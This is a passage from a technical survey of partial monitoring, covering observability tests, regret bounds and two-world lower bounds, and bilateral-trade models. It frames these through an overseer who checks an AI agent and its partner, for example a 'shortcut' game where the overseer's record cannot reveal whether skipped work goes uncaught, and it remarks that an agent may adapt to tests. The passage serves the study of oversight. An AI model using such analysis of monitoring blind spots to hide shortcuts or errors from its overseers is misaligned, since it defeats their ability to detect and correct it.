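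Changing one loss would be enough for the game to pass the test. If the first action lost 4 points under the sixth outcome instead of 6, the last two entries would both be −3. The player still couldn't tell the fifth outcome from the sixth, but it would no longer need to.

Some games are hopeless even though the player can distinguish every pair of outcomes by some action, so an analyst who looks only for indistinguishable pairs will miss them. Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to pay for a second reviewer, who helps only when the agent makes an error and the partner misses it. On each job, the overseer has time to check either the agent's draft or the partner's diligence, but not both. It can learn that the agent errs in 20% of jobs and that the partner is careless in 20%, but not how often both happen on the same job. That could be anywhere from never to 20% of jobs, and the second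 reviewer's value depends on it. With the outcomes in the order "both fine, only partner careless, only agent wrong, both", the shift in probabilities that neither check can detect is (1, −1, −1, 1).

### Which actions to compare

Published definitions differ on which pairs of actions must pass the test. Bartók and colleagues require all pairs to pass, as does *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*. Lattimore and Szepesvári require only pairs of neighbors to pass, which by the chain argument is the same as requiring all pairs of candidates to pass.

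The two versions can disagree when some actions are never best (dominated). Suppose the overseer in the choice example could also hand each translation to one of two outside agencies. Using an agency loses 3 points if it is busy and 2 if it is not. Exactly one agency is busy at any time, and nothing the overseer sees reveals which. The overseer cannot learn which agency is better, so the game is not globally observable under the all-pairs definition. But neither draft ever loses more than 1 point, so the overseer has no reason to use an agency and can still learn which kind of draft is better. To classify games like this reliably, the analyst should compare only candidates.

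Duplicate actions have the same losses under every outcome. Their loss difference is a row of zeros, which passes the test automatically, but their signals may differ. For the second reviewer, "hire and check the agent" and "hire and check the partner" are duplicates if both checks take the same time. Degenerate actions, which can tie for best but are never the only best choice, don't need comparing either. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that actions of all these kinds may still supply decisive information, so an analyst must keep them in the stack even when leaving them out of the comparisons.

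### Why some learnable games are hard

A game that passes may still be hard to learn. Easy games have a stronger property called local observability, which means the player can work out the loss difference between any two neighbors from the signals of those two actions alone. When two neighbors are nearly tied for best, the player loses little by trying both. If the player needs signals from a third action that is clearly worse, it loses substantially more each time it tries that action, however close the two neighbors are.

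In a game with only two actions, the pair being compared produces all the available signals, so the game can be trivial, easy or hopeless, but never hard. An overseer choosing between two policies who finds that the signals are enough can therefore expect regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ or better.

Dynamic pricing is a standard example of a hard game. A seller offers a product at a fixed price to a customer who has a private maximum they will pay. If the price is at or below that maximum, the customer buys and the seller loses the difference. Otherwise the customer doesn't buy and the seller loses a fixed amount. The seller sees only whether the customer buys. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* gives a version with three prices and a loss of 2 for a missed sale.

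| | Maximum $1 | Maximum $2 | Maximum $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price $1 | loss 0, sale | loss 1, sale | loss 2, sale |
| Price $2 | loss 2, no sale | loss 0, sale | loss 1, sale |
| Price $3 | loss 2, no sale | loss 2, no sale | loss 0, sale |

The loss difference between $2 and $1 is (2, −1, −1). The seller can compute it from the signals at $2, as twice the "no sale" row minus the "sale" row. The seller can also compare $3 with $2 from the signals at those two prices. But the difference between $3 and $1 is (2, 1, −2), which has different values for the first two kinds of customer. Those customers respond identically at both prices, so the seller has to try $2 to compare $3 with $1.

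Suppose 44% of customers would pay at most $1, 8% at most $2 and 48% at most $3. Prices of $1 and $3 then both have an average loss of 1.04, and $2 has an average loss of 1.36. If the first two shares are instead 48% and 4%, the best price is $1. If they are 40% and 12%, it is $3. In all three cases every customer buys at $1 and 48% buy at $3. Only the share who buy at $2 differs, so the seller has to try $2 to tell the cases apart. Each trial of $2 has an average loss 0.24 to 0.44 points higher than that of the best price.

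To prove that such games are hard, Bartók and colleagues start from an outcome distribution under which two neighboring actions tie, then shift it by order $T^{-1/3}$ in either direction. Feedback from the two neighbors doesn't reveal the shift, but feedback from a third action does. The player must either try the third action often enough to detect the shift or risk choosing the wrong neighbor, and either way the regret is at least of order $T^{2/3}$. In a hopeless game no action reveals the shift, so its size doesn't have to shrink as $T$ grows.

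Local observability also explains why the loss for asking changes the class of the spam game. If that loss is 1/4, asking is the best action whenever between 25% and 75% of messages are spam. The two labels are then never tied for best, and each has only asking as its neighbor. Since asking reveals the true label, the game is easy. Lattimore and Szepesvári use this game to explain how their algorithm explores. A filter that labels 20 messages by coin flip has an average loss of 10, while asking about all 20 has a loss of 5 and also gives the filter 20 true labels. If the loss for asking is more than 1/2, the labels become neighbors. Neither reveals anything, so the filter can learn only by asking, which is never the best action. At exactly 1/2, asking ties with both labels when half the messages are spam. The full definition of local observability lets the player use signals from actions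 that tie in this way, so the game is still easy.

If the two labels are exactly tied and asking incurs a high loss, a filter that asks until it has determined which label is better will never stop. Its regret then grows linearly, even though the game is hard rather than hopeless. For randomly drawn outcomes, Bartók and colleagues prevent this by limiting purely informational actions to about $T^{2/3}$ rounds. They also show that the same algorithm's regret falls to order $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor, if the neighboring actions that can be compared only through a third action's signals are never close to tying for best. The player doesn't have to know in advance that this condition holds.

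### The linear test and outside knowledge

The test also works when the hidden facts of a round are quantities rather than outcomes from a finite list. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) describes the environment by an unknown vector $\theta$. Each action $a$ has a known vector $\phi_a$ and a known matrix $M_a$. Its average reward is $\phi_a\cdot\theta$, and its signals are $M_a\theta$ plus random noise. A finite game fits this description if $\theta$ is the list of outcome frequencies, $\phi_a$ is the action's loss row with its signs reversed, and $M_a$ is its signal matrix.

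The 2020 paper allows $\theta$ to point in any direction, whereas outcome frequencies cannot be negative and must add up to one. Its four-class theorem therefore neither implies the finite one nor follows from it. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* closes this gap for randomly drawn outcomes by letting the player restrict $\theta$ to a convex set $\Theta$ of possible values. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions in which two members of $\Theta$ can differ. The game is globally observable if, for all candidates $a$ and $b$,

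$$P(\phi_a-\phi_b)\in\operatorname{span}\{\text{columns of } P M_c^{\top} : c \text{ any action}\}.$$

A shift counts only if it leads from one possible world to another, so an overseer can check whether something it already knows would keep a game from being hopeless. In the blame example, suppose the overseer knows from years of earlier work that the partner is at fault in exactly 10% of jobs. The damaging shift moves jobs from "agent at fault" to "partner at fault", which is now impossible because the partner's share is fixed. The loss from correcting the agent minus the loss from correcting the partner becomes 0.2 minus the failure rate. The overseer should therefore correct the agent if more than 20% of jobs fail, and the partner if fewer do.

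This fix works only if the overseer knows the partner's fault rate exactly. If the overseer knows only that the partner is at fault in 5% to 15% of jobs, the shift is possible again and the game fails the test. The range still helps, because the overseer can tell which choice is better unless the failure rate is between 10% and 30%. The 10% figure may also be out of date if the partner has worked differently since the agent arrived.

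In an example from the same paper, a player compares items two at a time and sees a noisy difference in their value, but can compare only certain pairs. The game passes the test exactly when a chain of comparisons connects every pair of items, and the guarantee gets worse as the longest chain needed grows. An overseer with side-by-side trials of versions 1 and 2 of an agent, and of versions 2 and 3, can thus rank versions 1 and 3. If no trial links an old series of agents with a new one, the overseer can rank agents only within each series.

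### Signals that are barely enough

The test is pass or fail, but a game that barely passes can take a very long time to learn. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* quantifies this difficulty for linear games with arbitrary sequences of losses. Its regret bounds depend on how large the weights must be to turn signals into loss differences. Large weights magnify random fluctuations in the signals, so the player needs more rounds to average them out. In easy games the bound grows in proportion to the total size of the weights, and in hard games it grows with the 2/3 power of that size.

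In one of its examples, the signal is mostly the average loss of all $k$ actions, which is the same whichever action the player takes. Only a share $\varepsilon$ of the signal is the loss of the chosen action. The player can recover the difference between two actions by subtracting their signals and dividing by $\varepsilon$, so the game is easy for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. The guarantee, however, is of order

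$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{kT\log k},$$

and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, regret is a hundred times as large as in an ordinary bandit, and the player needs about 10,000 times as many rounds to reach the same average shortfall. At zero the signals of all actions are identical and the game is hopeless. A result to which an agent contributes very little poses a similar problem for its overseer, who may have a game that passes the test and still not have enough rounds to learn from it.

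Showing the player an average over only some of the actions can move a game into a worse class. In another of the paper's games, actions form a network, and the player sees the average loss of the chosen action and its neighbors. If three actions are in a line, the first shows the average of losses 1 and 2, the middle one shows the average of all three losses, and the third shows the average of losses 2 and 3. Twice the difference between the first and third signals is the difference between losses 1 and 3, and adding the middle signal lets the player calculate the other differences. The game therefore passes the test, but it is hard because the player cannot compare the first action with the middle one without trying the third. Games of this kind are easy only if the network has no connections between actions, which makes them ordinary bandits. If all three actions are connected to each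 other, each shows the same overall average, and the game is hopeless.

These guarantees are not tight for finite games because they assume that the hidden loss vector can vary in every direction, and outcome frequencies cannot. The analyst still calculates the weights for a finite game in the fourth step of the test, and very large weights are a warning that the game may be learnable in principle but not in practice.

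## Calculating the loss that no algorithm avoids

If a game is not globally observable, there are two sets of outcome frequencies that have different best actions but produce the same signal frequencies. An overseer can calculate from the loss table how much it must lose under at least one of them, whatever method it uses.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose the overseer has two actions and doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. The environment draws each round's outcome at random, with frequencies $p$ in the first world and $q$ in the second. Under either action, each signal has the same probability in both worlds. In the first world, the second action loses an average of $a$ more points per round than the first action, while in the second world the first action loses an average of $b$ more.

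1. Before the first round the overseer has seen nothing, so its chance of picking each action is the same in both worlds.
2. Whichever action it picks, each signal is equally likely in both worlds. Every possible history, meaning the list of actions and signals so far, therefore has the same probability in both.
3. The overseer's next choice can depend only on its history and on its own coin tosses, so the chances are again the same in both worlds. This holds in every later round too.
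4. Let $m$ be the average share of rounds in which the overseer takes the second action. It is the same number in both worlds. In the first world these rounds are the mistakes, and the expected regret is at least $amT$. In the second world the other rounds are the mistakes, and the expected regret is at least $b(1-m)T$.
5. Changing $m$ to lower one of these amounts raises the other. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, which happens at $m=b/(a+b)$. Both are then

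$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,T.$$

The overseer's expected regret is therefore at least $ab/(a+b)$ per round in at least one of the two worlds. Step 4 gives a lower bound because regret compares the overseer with the action that did best on the outcomes that occurred, and that action may by luck do slightly better than its average. The bound also holds in the standard model, where the sequence of outcomes is fixed in advance, because at least one sequence must have regret at least as high as the average over random sequences.

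The bound lies between half of the smaller loss and all of it. If a mistake loses 1 point in one world and only 0.01 in the other, the bound is just under 0.01, because an overseer can nearly always choose the action that loses only 0.01 when it is wrong.

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed that in a hopeless game the regret is linear with probability at least one half, so the high expected regret is not due to a few rare disasters. In the case of two actions, this is because at least one action takes up half the rounds or more in any run of the game. Since every run is equally likely in both worlds, in at least one world the overseer has at least an even chance of being wrong in half the rounds or more.

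With more than two actions, the formula still gives a valid bound if $a$ and $b$ are the smallest regrets a wrong action can cause in each world, but the bound may be too low. Suppose a player of matching pennies in the dark may also keep the coin in their pocket, at a loss of 0.3. The smallest regret from a wrong action is then 0.3 whether the opponent always shows heads or always shows tails, so the formula gives 0.15. But the player can't guarantee a regret below 0.3 per round, because the only alternative is to guess, and guessing loses at least 0.5 on average against one of the two opponents. A linear program that minimizes the larger of the two regrets gives the exact figure for any two worlds.

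### The numbers for four examples

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved that regret is linear by using two worlds a small step apart, on either side of a tie between neighboring actions. A step of any size is enough for that proof, but getting the largest bound requires moving the worlds further apart, which is possible until some outcome's frequency reaches zero. The table shows the results for the blame, shortcut and six-outcome games, and for the overseer who may hire a second reviewer.

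| Game | First world | Second world | $a$ | $b$ | Bound per round | Bound over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | agent at fault in every job | partner at fault in every job | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Shortcut | partner would catch every flaw | partner would miss every flaw | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 210 |
| Six outcomes | 44% first, 56% fifth | 44% first, 56% sixth | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.279 | 279 |
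| Second reviewer | agent's and partner's lapses never coincide | their lapses always coincide | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 37.5 |

In the blame example, the bound of 0.5 applies only when every job fails, and it is lower when fewer do. Suppose 40% of jobs fail. In the two most distant worlds that fit this record, either the agent causes all the failures or the partner does. A wrong choice adds 0.4 per round to the regret in either world, so the bound is 0.2. In general, the bound is half the failure rate, and an overseer who tosses a coin to decide whom to correct never has an expected regret per round above it.

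In the shortcut example, proper work loses 0.3 points more than necessary if the partner would catch every flaw. If the partner would miss every flaw, a shortcut loses 1 point and proper work loses 0.3, so the shortcut loses 0.7 more than necessary. The bound is $0.3\times0.7/(0.3+0.7)=0.21$.

In the first world of the six-outcome game, the first action loses an average of $0.44\times1+0.56\times5=3.24$ points per round and the second loses $0.44\times6+0.56\times2=3.76$. In the second world, the averages are $0.44\times1+0.56\times6=3.80$ and $0.44\times6+0.56\times1=3.20$. The wrong action therefore loses an extra 0.52 points per round in the first world and 0.60 in the second, so the bound is $0.312/1.12$, or about 0.279. The highest bound from any pair of worlds in this game is $45-20\sqrt5$, also about 0.279, with the ambiguous signal in 55.9% of rounds. Because losses in this game run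 from 1 to 6 points, the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. On a scale from 0 to 1 it would be about 0.056.

Suppose that hiring the second reviewer costs 0.05 per job and each uncaught error adds a loss of 1. As before, the agent errs in 20% of jobs and the partner is careless in 20%, but no check shows how often both happen on the same job. If they never coincide, hiring the reviewer wastes 0.05 per job. If they always coincide, not hiring the reviewer loses 0.20 per job, which is 0.15 more than hiring one.

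These figures vary widely, and a hopeless game can have a very small one. The six-outcome game would pass the test if its first action lost 4 points under the sixth outcome. If the action lost 4.1 points, the game would be hopeless, but the bound would be only about 0.016 points per round, or 16 points in a thousand rounds. The total shortfall in a hard game could easily be larger than that over a thousand rounds, although its average per round would eventually fall below the hopeless game's. An overseer who learns that a game is hopeless should therefore calculate the bound before deciding how much the problem matters.

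### More rounds and better algorithms

The proof assumes only that the overseer's choices depend on its history and its own coin tosses, so the bound applies even to a method with unlimited computing power. It also applies to an overseer who knows the exact outcome frequencies of both worlds and is unsure only which one it is in. A more detailed model of the partner's behavior would therefore help only if it ruled out one of the worlds or made them less different.

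More rounds don't help either, because histories of any length have the same probabilities in both worlds. In the shortcut example, the worst-case regret is at least 210 points after a thousand rounds and at least 210,000 after a million.

Randomizing can reduce an overseer's regret to the bound but not below it. The next table gives the regret per round for four ways of playing the shortcut game.

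| Overseer's method | Partner would catch every flaw | Partner would miss every flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Always proper work | 0.3 | 0 |
| Always the shortcut | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fair coin | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Shortcut in a random 30% of rounds | 0.21 | 0.21 |

All four methods have linear regret in the worst case, but the second method's worst-case regret is more than three times the fourth's. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that the coefficient of the linear regret in hopeless games can depend on the algorithm, and they leave open how to refine the definition of regret to separate good algorithms from bad ones in these games. An overseer may also prefer a criterion other than worst-case regret, because the fourth method has the lowest worst-case regret but its total loss can be 0.51 per round, while the loss from proper work never exceeds 0.3.

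The overseer also can't detect its regret from its own data. Suppose it requires proper work for a thousand rounds. Its regret is zero if the partner would have missed every flaw and 300 points if the partner would have caught them all, but its record is a thousand acceptances in both cases. Any estimate of regret calculated from this record is therefore the same in both cases, and wrong by at least 150 points in one of them. An alarm meant to go off when regret gets too high would likewise go off equally often in both cases.

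The usual signs of successful learning can still appear. In the blame example, a chart of the estimated failure rate would look steadier over time, but after a thousand jobs the overseer's estimate of the agent's share of the failures would be no better than before the first.

### Luck and prior knowledge

The theorem concerns the worst case. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* likewise concludes that the learner suffers linear regret in the worst case because it can't distinguish between actions that might each be best. An overseer who always requires proper work has no regret if the partner would miss more than 30% of flaws. If the partner would miss exactly 30%, the two policies are equally good, so no method does worse than another on average. In the six-outcome game, the overseer can sometimes tell from the signal frequencies which action is better. For example,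 if the ambiguous signal never appears, the overseer can identify every outcome and so learn which action to take.

An overseer may also have good reasons for its choice that don't come from the record. Suppose it has worked with similar partners before and thinks there is a 90% chance that this one misses 10% of flaws and a 10% chance that it misses half of them. The wrong policy loses 0.2 points per round in either case. If the overseer chooses the shortcut, its expected regret is $0.1\times0.2=0.02$ per round, or 20 points in a thousand rounds. This is consistent with the two-world bound for these partners, which is 0.1 per round, or 100 points, because the overseer would still lose 200 points with the worse partner. Its expected regret is below the bound because it considers that partner unlikely.

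A thousand acceptances do not change this judgment, because they are certain under both hypotheses, and under Bayes' rule evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. The odds are still nine to one at the end of the year. An overseer who has become more confident in the partner because everything went well has made a mistake, even if the partner is reliable.

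Prior knowledge can reduce the bound without removing it. Suppose the overseer in the blame example knows only that the partner is at fault in 5% to 15% of jobs. The game is still hopeless, but the worst case is now a 20% failure rate, where the agent could be at fault in 15% of jobs and the partner in 5%, or the other way round. A wrong choice adds 0.1 to the loss per round in either case, so the bound is 0.05 per round. Without this knowledge the worst-case bound was 0.5, so even a rough range reduces it by a factor of ten. However, the overseer can rely on the lower figure only if the range is correct, and in this game it may not be able to detect an error in the range from its own record.

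### Scarce, late and slow feedback

An oversight problem is not hopeless just because feedback is rare, though people may call it that. In the shortcut example, suppose clients notice and complain about 1% of the flaws the partner misses, and the overseer knows this percentage. If the agent takes the shortcut 3,000 times, the overseer can expect 3 complaints if the partner misses 10% of flaws and 15 if the partner misses half. An overseer who decides that the partner is unreliable if there are at least eight complaints will be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case. With the unreliable partner, the 3,000 shortcuts lose about 600 points more than proper work would have lost. That is a large loss, but the overseer takes it only once. If clients never complained, the overseer could go on losing points at the same rate indefinitely.

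The problem is also different when the overseer has to incur a loss to get feedback, as in the spam game, because regret then needn't grow faster than $T^{2/3}$.

Delay slows learning but does not prevent it. Suppose every signal arrives 100 rounds late in a game that is otherwise easy. The overseer can run 101 copies of a learning method and let them take turns, so that each copy has received its last signal before it acts again. If one copy has a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, the 101 copies together have a regret of at most $\sqrt{101\,T}$, about ten times as much. The average regret per round still shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. If the signals arrive only after the overseer's last decision, however, the overseer must make every decision without them.

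An overseer can distinguish these problems from hopelessness by checking whether any available action would produce even slightly different signal frequencies in the two worlds.

### Games with infinitely many outcomes

Finite games have a clear gap between learnable and hopeless: none has a minimax regret that grows as a power of $T$ strictly between 2/3 and 1, as Bartók and colleagues show in a diagram of the possible exponents. Lattimore proves that the gap disappears when there can be infinitely many outcomes, using a game with only two actions.

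The game is built from finite games of different sizes. In the game of size $g$, each action can produce $g$ different signals and there are $2g-1$ outcomes. The table shows the game of size 3, in which every loss is either 0 or $x$.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | loss 0, signal A | loss $x$, signal B | loss 0, signal B | loss $x$, signal C | loss 0, signal C |
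| Second action | loss $x$, signal D | loss 0, signal D | loss $x$, signal E | loss 0, signal E | loss $x$, signal F |

The first action is better under the odd outcomes and the second under the even ones, so the player needs to know how common the even outcomes are. It can work this out in steps, starting with outcome 1, which has the same frequency as signal A. Subtracting that from the frequency of signal D gives the frequency of outcome 2, subtracting the result from the frequency of signal B gives that of outcome 3, and so on along the row. But each subtraction adds the random error of another estimate. In any weighted sum of signals that gives the loss difference, at least one weight has a magnitude of $(g-1)x$ or more.

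Each of these finite games is easy, because it has two actions and passes the test. The difficulty lies in the constant. According to a lower bound by Lattimore and Szepesvári, the regret in the game of size $g$ is at least of the order of the smaller of

$$g\,x\sqrt{T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad x\,T.$$

In the infinite game, the environment can choose a game of any size $g$ in every round, and the player is told the size. Larger games have smaller losses, with $x=g^{-r}$ for a fixed $r$ between 0 and 1. Small games are quick to learn and very large ones have very small losses, so the worst size for the player is in between, at about $g=\sqrt{T}$, where both expressions equal $T^{1-r/2}$. Lattimore also shows that an algorithm can match this rate up to a logarithmic factor. Varying $r$ therefore gives every exponent strictly between 1/2 and 1, and finite games already give 1/2 and 1.

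In a game with an exponent of 0.9, the average shortfall shrinks, but very slowly. A player needs about 1,000 times as many rounds to halve it, compared with four times as many in an easy game and eight times as many in a hard game.

Lattimore's main theorem puts all of these games on one scale by comparing regret with information. For a given uncertainty about the world, it considers the ratio

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret in one round})^{\lambda}}{\text{information gained in that round}},$$

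where the information measures how much the signal frequencies differ between the possible worlds. The player chooses its action probabilities to make the ratio small. Let $\lambda_*$ be the threshold above which the ratio stays below some fixed limit for every kind of uncertainty. The minimax regret then grows roughly like $T^{1-1/\lambda_*}$. The threshold is 2 for easy games and 3 for hard ones, which gives the familiar exponents of 1/2 and 2/3, and it is $2/r$ for the infinite game. In a hopeless game, the two-world pair makes the information zero while the regret stays positive. The ratio is then infinite for every $\lambda$, and the exponent is 1.

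No game with finitely many actions has a regret exponent strictly between 0 and 1/2, even if it has infinitely many outcomes. Lattimore argues that if no single action is best under every outcome, the environment can use only a finite set of outcomes on which the game is still not trivial. The theorem for finite games then requires regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$.

The construction also matters for finite games with many outcomes. The game of size 1,000 has 1,999 outcomes and belongs to the easy class, so its average shortfall eventually shrinks. But if $x$ is 1, its regret is at least of order $T$, as in a hopeless game, until $T$ reaches about a million rounds.

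## One visible result, several parties: what models of trade and partnership show

The best-studied case of a result that depends on two parties' choices is bilateral trade, in which a platform proposes a price and a trade occurs only if both a seller and a buyer accept it. Models of such trade show which extra observations make a joint result informative, and economists' models of partnerships show what is lost when nobody can tell who is responsible for a failure. Neither body of work concerns the oversight of AI.

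### A price that both parties must accept

*Bilateral Trade* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) models a platform that posts a price $p$ to a new seller and a new buyer in each round. The seller's private valuation $s$ is the lowest price they would take, and the buyer's valuation $b$ is the highest they would pay. Both lie between 0 and 1. The parties trade if $s\le p\le b$. The platform aims for a large gain from trade, which is $b-s$ if the parties trade and zero if they don't. Regret compares the platform's total gain with that of the best fixed price.

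Here the price is the action, the pair of valuations is the outcome, and the trade or its absence is the result. The result doesn't reveal the gain. If both parties accept a price of 0.5, their valuations may be 0 and 1, making the gain as large as possible, or 0.49 and 0.51, making it almost zero. If they don't trade, the price may have been wrong, or there may have been nothing to gain at any price. Since prices and valuations are continuous, the classification theorem for finite games doesn't apply directly, but the same kind of reasoning does.

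The table gives the order of the minimax regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the pairs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. "Bounded density" means valuations are not too concentrated in any small region.

| What the platform sees | One price for both parties | A separate price for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both valuations | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Each party's answer | $T^{2/3}$ if valuations are independent with bounded density, otherwise $T$ | $T^{3/4}$ with bounded density |
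| Only whether they traded | $T$, even if valuations are independent with bounded density | $T^{3/4}$ with bounded density |

A platform that sees both valuations can calculate the gain every price would have produced and post the price with the best record so far. If it sees only whether each party accepts the price, it has to estimate the gain. At price $p$, the gain from a trade is $(b-p)+(p-s)$, where the first term is the buyer's part and the second is the seller's. If the two valuations are independent, the average of the buyer's part is the share of sellers who accept $p$ multiplied by the area under the buyers' acceptance curve to the right of $p$. The seller's part has the same form.

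The platform can learn the share of sellers by posting $p$, but to estimate the area it must post many other prices, most of them bad. The algorithm in the 2021 paper posts random prices for the first $T^{2/3}$ rounds. It then runs a bandit algorithm on a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ prices, using the estimated areas. Over a million rounds, that means 10,000 random prices and a grid of 100. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, because in some markets the only informative prices are clearly bad, like asking the user in the spam game.

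### Two markets with the same trade rate

If the platform posts one price and sees only whether the parties traded, it observes the product of the sellers' and buyers' acceptance rates. A trade rate of 72% could mean that 90% of sellers and 80% of buyers accept, or the reverse. Trying other prices narrows the possibilities, since sellers accept more often as the price rises and buyers less often, but it doesn't always identify the two rates.

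Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this with two markets in which valuations are independent and have smooth, bounded densities. In the first market, both valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, so a share $p$ of sellers and $1-p$ of buyers accept the price $p$. In the second, the shares are

$$\frac{4p}{4-p^2+p^3}\quad\text{for sellers and}\quad \frac{(1-p)(4-p^2+p^3)}{4}\quad\text{for buyers}.$$

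The factor $4-p^2+p^3$ cancels, so the trade rate is $p(1-p)$ in both markets at every price. At a price of 0.5, half of each group accepts in the first market, while 51.6% of sellers and 48.4% of buyers accept in the second. Any given record of trades is therefore as likely in one market as in the other. The best prices differ, so the two-world argument gives linear regret.

The best price is 0.5 in the first market and about 0.5014 in the second, so the loss from this pair is tiny. A platform that always posted the price halfway between them would lose less than one point over four million rounds in either market. The pair establishes how fast the loss grows but is little guide to how much a platform should expect to lose. Correlated valuations can make the loss far larger, even for a platform that sees each party's answer.

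### When separate answers are not enough

Suppose that a third of sellers have low valuations, a third middle and a third high, and that the same is true of buyers. Valuations are uniformly distributed within each range. The two markets in the next table have the same sellers and buyers but pair them differently.

| Seller's valuation | Buyer's valuation, first market | Buyer's valuation, second market |
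|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/8 | 3/8 to 1/2 | 5/8 to 3/4 |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 7/8 to 1 | 3/8 to 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 5/8 | 5/8 to 3/4 | 7/8 to 1 |

At a price of 3/8 in the first market, the pairs in the top two rows trade, with average gains of 3/8 and 5/8. Each row makes up a third of the pairs, so the average gain is 1/3 per round. At a price of 5/8, the pairs in the bottom two rows trade, and the average gain is 1/4 per round. In the second market, the average gain per round is 1/4 at a price of 3/8 and 1/3 at a price of 5/8.

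The platform can't find out which market it is in, although it sees both answers in every round. In either market, two thirds of the sellers and all the buyers accept a price of 3/8, and all the sellers and two thirds of the buyers accept 5/8. At 1/2, both parties accept in a third of the pairs, only the seller accepts in another third, and only the buyer accepts in the rest. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the answers have the same frequencies in both markets at every other price too. Every price is at least 1/12 worse than the best one in at least one of the markets, so the regret is at least $T/24$, or about 42 points in a thousand rounds. A platform that sees only whether the parties traded has less information, so the same bound applies.

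Correlation between the two parties can also come from changing conditions. *Repeated Bilateral Trade Against a Smoothed Adversary* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) considers a market where the two valuations are independent within each round but their distributions change between rounds. In each round, the environment picks one row of the table and then draws the two valuations independently within that row's ranges. The bound is still $T/24$, because choosing rows at random produces the same data as the original market. Similarly, an AI agent and its partner may work independently on each job but both do worse on difficult ones. An overseer who doesn't record each job's difficulty would then see a correlation between their results.

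Unlike the overseer in the second-reviewer example, the platform sees both parties' answers every time. It still cannot learn which price to choose, because it always asks both about the same price. Separate reports on each party therefore do not guarantee that an overseer can choose well.

### A needle in a haystack

Independent valuations don't help if they are concentrated at single points. In another example from the 2021 paper, the seller's valuation is 0 or $x$ and the buyer's is $x$ or 1, each with probability one half, where $x$ is an unknown number close to 1/2. At a price of exactly $x$, both parties always accept, and the average gain is about 1/2. At any other price near $x$, one of the parties refuses half the time, and the average gain is about 3/8. A platform that never finds $x$ therefore has a regret of about $T/8$.

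Linear regret has a different cause here. Only one of infinitely many prices is good, and the platform gains nothing from a price that is nearly right. The signals are still informative, because a refusal from the seller means the price is below $x$ and a refusal from the buyer means it is above, so the platform can keep halving the range in which $x$ must lie. If it had to choose from a short list of prices that included $x$, it could try each one.

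A small subsidy also solves the problem. If the platform pays the seller slightly more than $x$ and charges the buyer slightly less, both accept, and the platform no longer needs to know $x$ exactly. *A Stronger Benchmark for Online Bilateral Trade* (Lunghi, Piccinato and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that first builds up a profit and then uses it to fund such price pairs. This method achieves regret of order $T^{3/4}$ even when an adversary chooses the valuations. Without subsidies, regret against an adversary is linear even if the platform sees both valuations after every round, because the adversary can arrange that some fixed price would have led to a trade every time while the platform's own price fails to produce one at least half the time.

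An overseer choosing among a few policies is unlikely to have to find a rare good option among a great many, but one tuning an agent with many continuous settings might. In that case the remedy is a better search method, and more detailed signals would not help much.

### Separate prices for the two parties

The platform can learn from the single bit if it may post one price to the seller and a higher one to the buyer, keeping the difference. In the table of paired valuations, it could offer the seller 0.2 and ask the buyer for 0.55. Only sellers in the top row accept 0.2. Their buyers refuse 0.55 in the first market and accept it in the second, so the pair never trades in the first market and trades a third of the time in the second. In the second market, the chance of seeing no trades in 20 such trials is about 0.03%. The 20 trials lose less than 7 points, while a platform restricted to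 one price can lose 42 points in a thousand rounds, and its losses keep growing.

The general method estimates the two parts of the gain separately. To learn the buyer's part at price $p$, the platform posts $p$ to the seller and a random price between $p$ and 1 to the buyer. A buyer with a valuation $b$ above $p$ accepts with probability $(b-p)/(1-p)$, so the trade rate multiplied by $1-p$ is the buyer's average part at that price. For the seller's part, the platform posts $p$ to the buyer and a random lower price to the seller. Each trial tests both members of the same pair, so their valuations don't have to be independent. The valuations must have a bounded density, however, to ensure that some price on a finite grid comes close enough to the best one.

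Learning this way is slow. The algorithm in the 2021 paper tests about $T^{1/4}$ prices, each for somewhat more than $\sqrt T$ rounds, and then posts the best of them from then on. With the tuning given in the paper, it would spend about 442,000 of the first million rounds on tests. Its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the average shortfall takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds, compared with eight times as many in a hard finite game. The paper left open whether a better algorithm could reach $T^{2/3}$, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper that none can. In the markets they constructed, the tests that reveal the value of one price add a lot of regret and give no information about the other prices, so the platform has to incur that regret separately for each price.

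With separate prices, seeing each party's answer gives no better rate than seeing only whether they traded. With a common price and correlated valuations, even separate answers aren't enough. In this model, varying what each party faces therefore helps more than watching each party respond. An overseer that controls the conditions facing an AI agent and its partner can apply the idea by changing one's conditions while leaving the other's alone. The comparison is limited because the platform's traders are new in every round and have no reason to misrepresent what they would accept, whereas an agent and its partner work together repeatedly and may adapt to the tests.

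### Later results on the same bit

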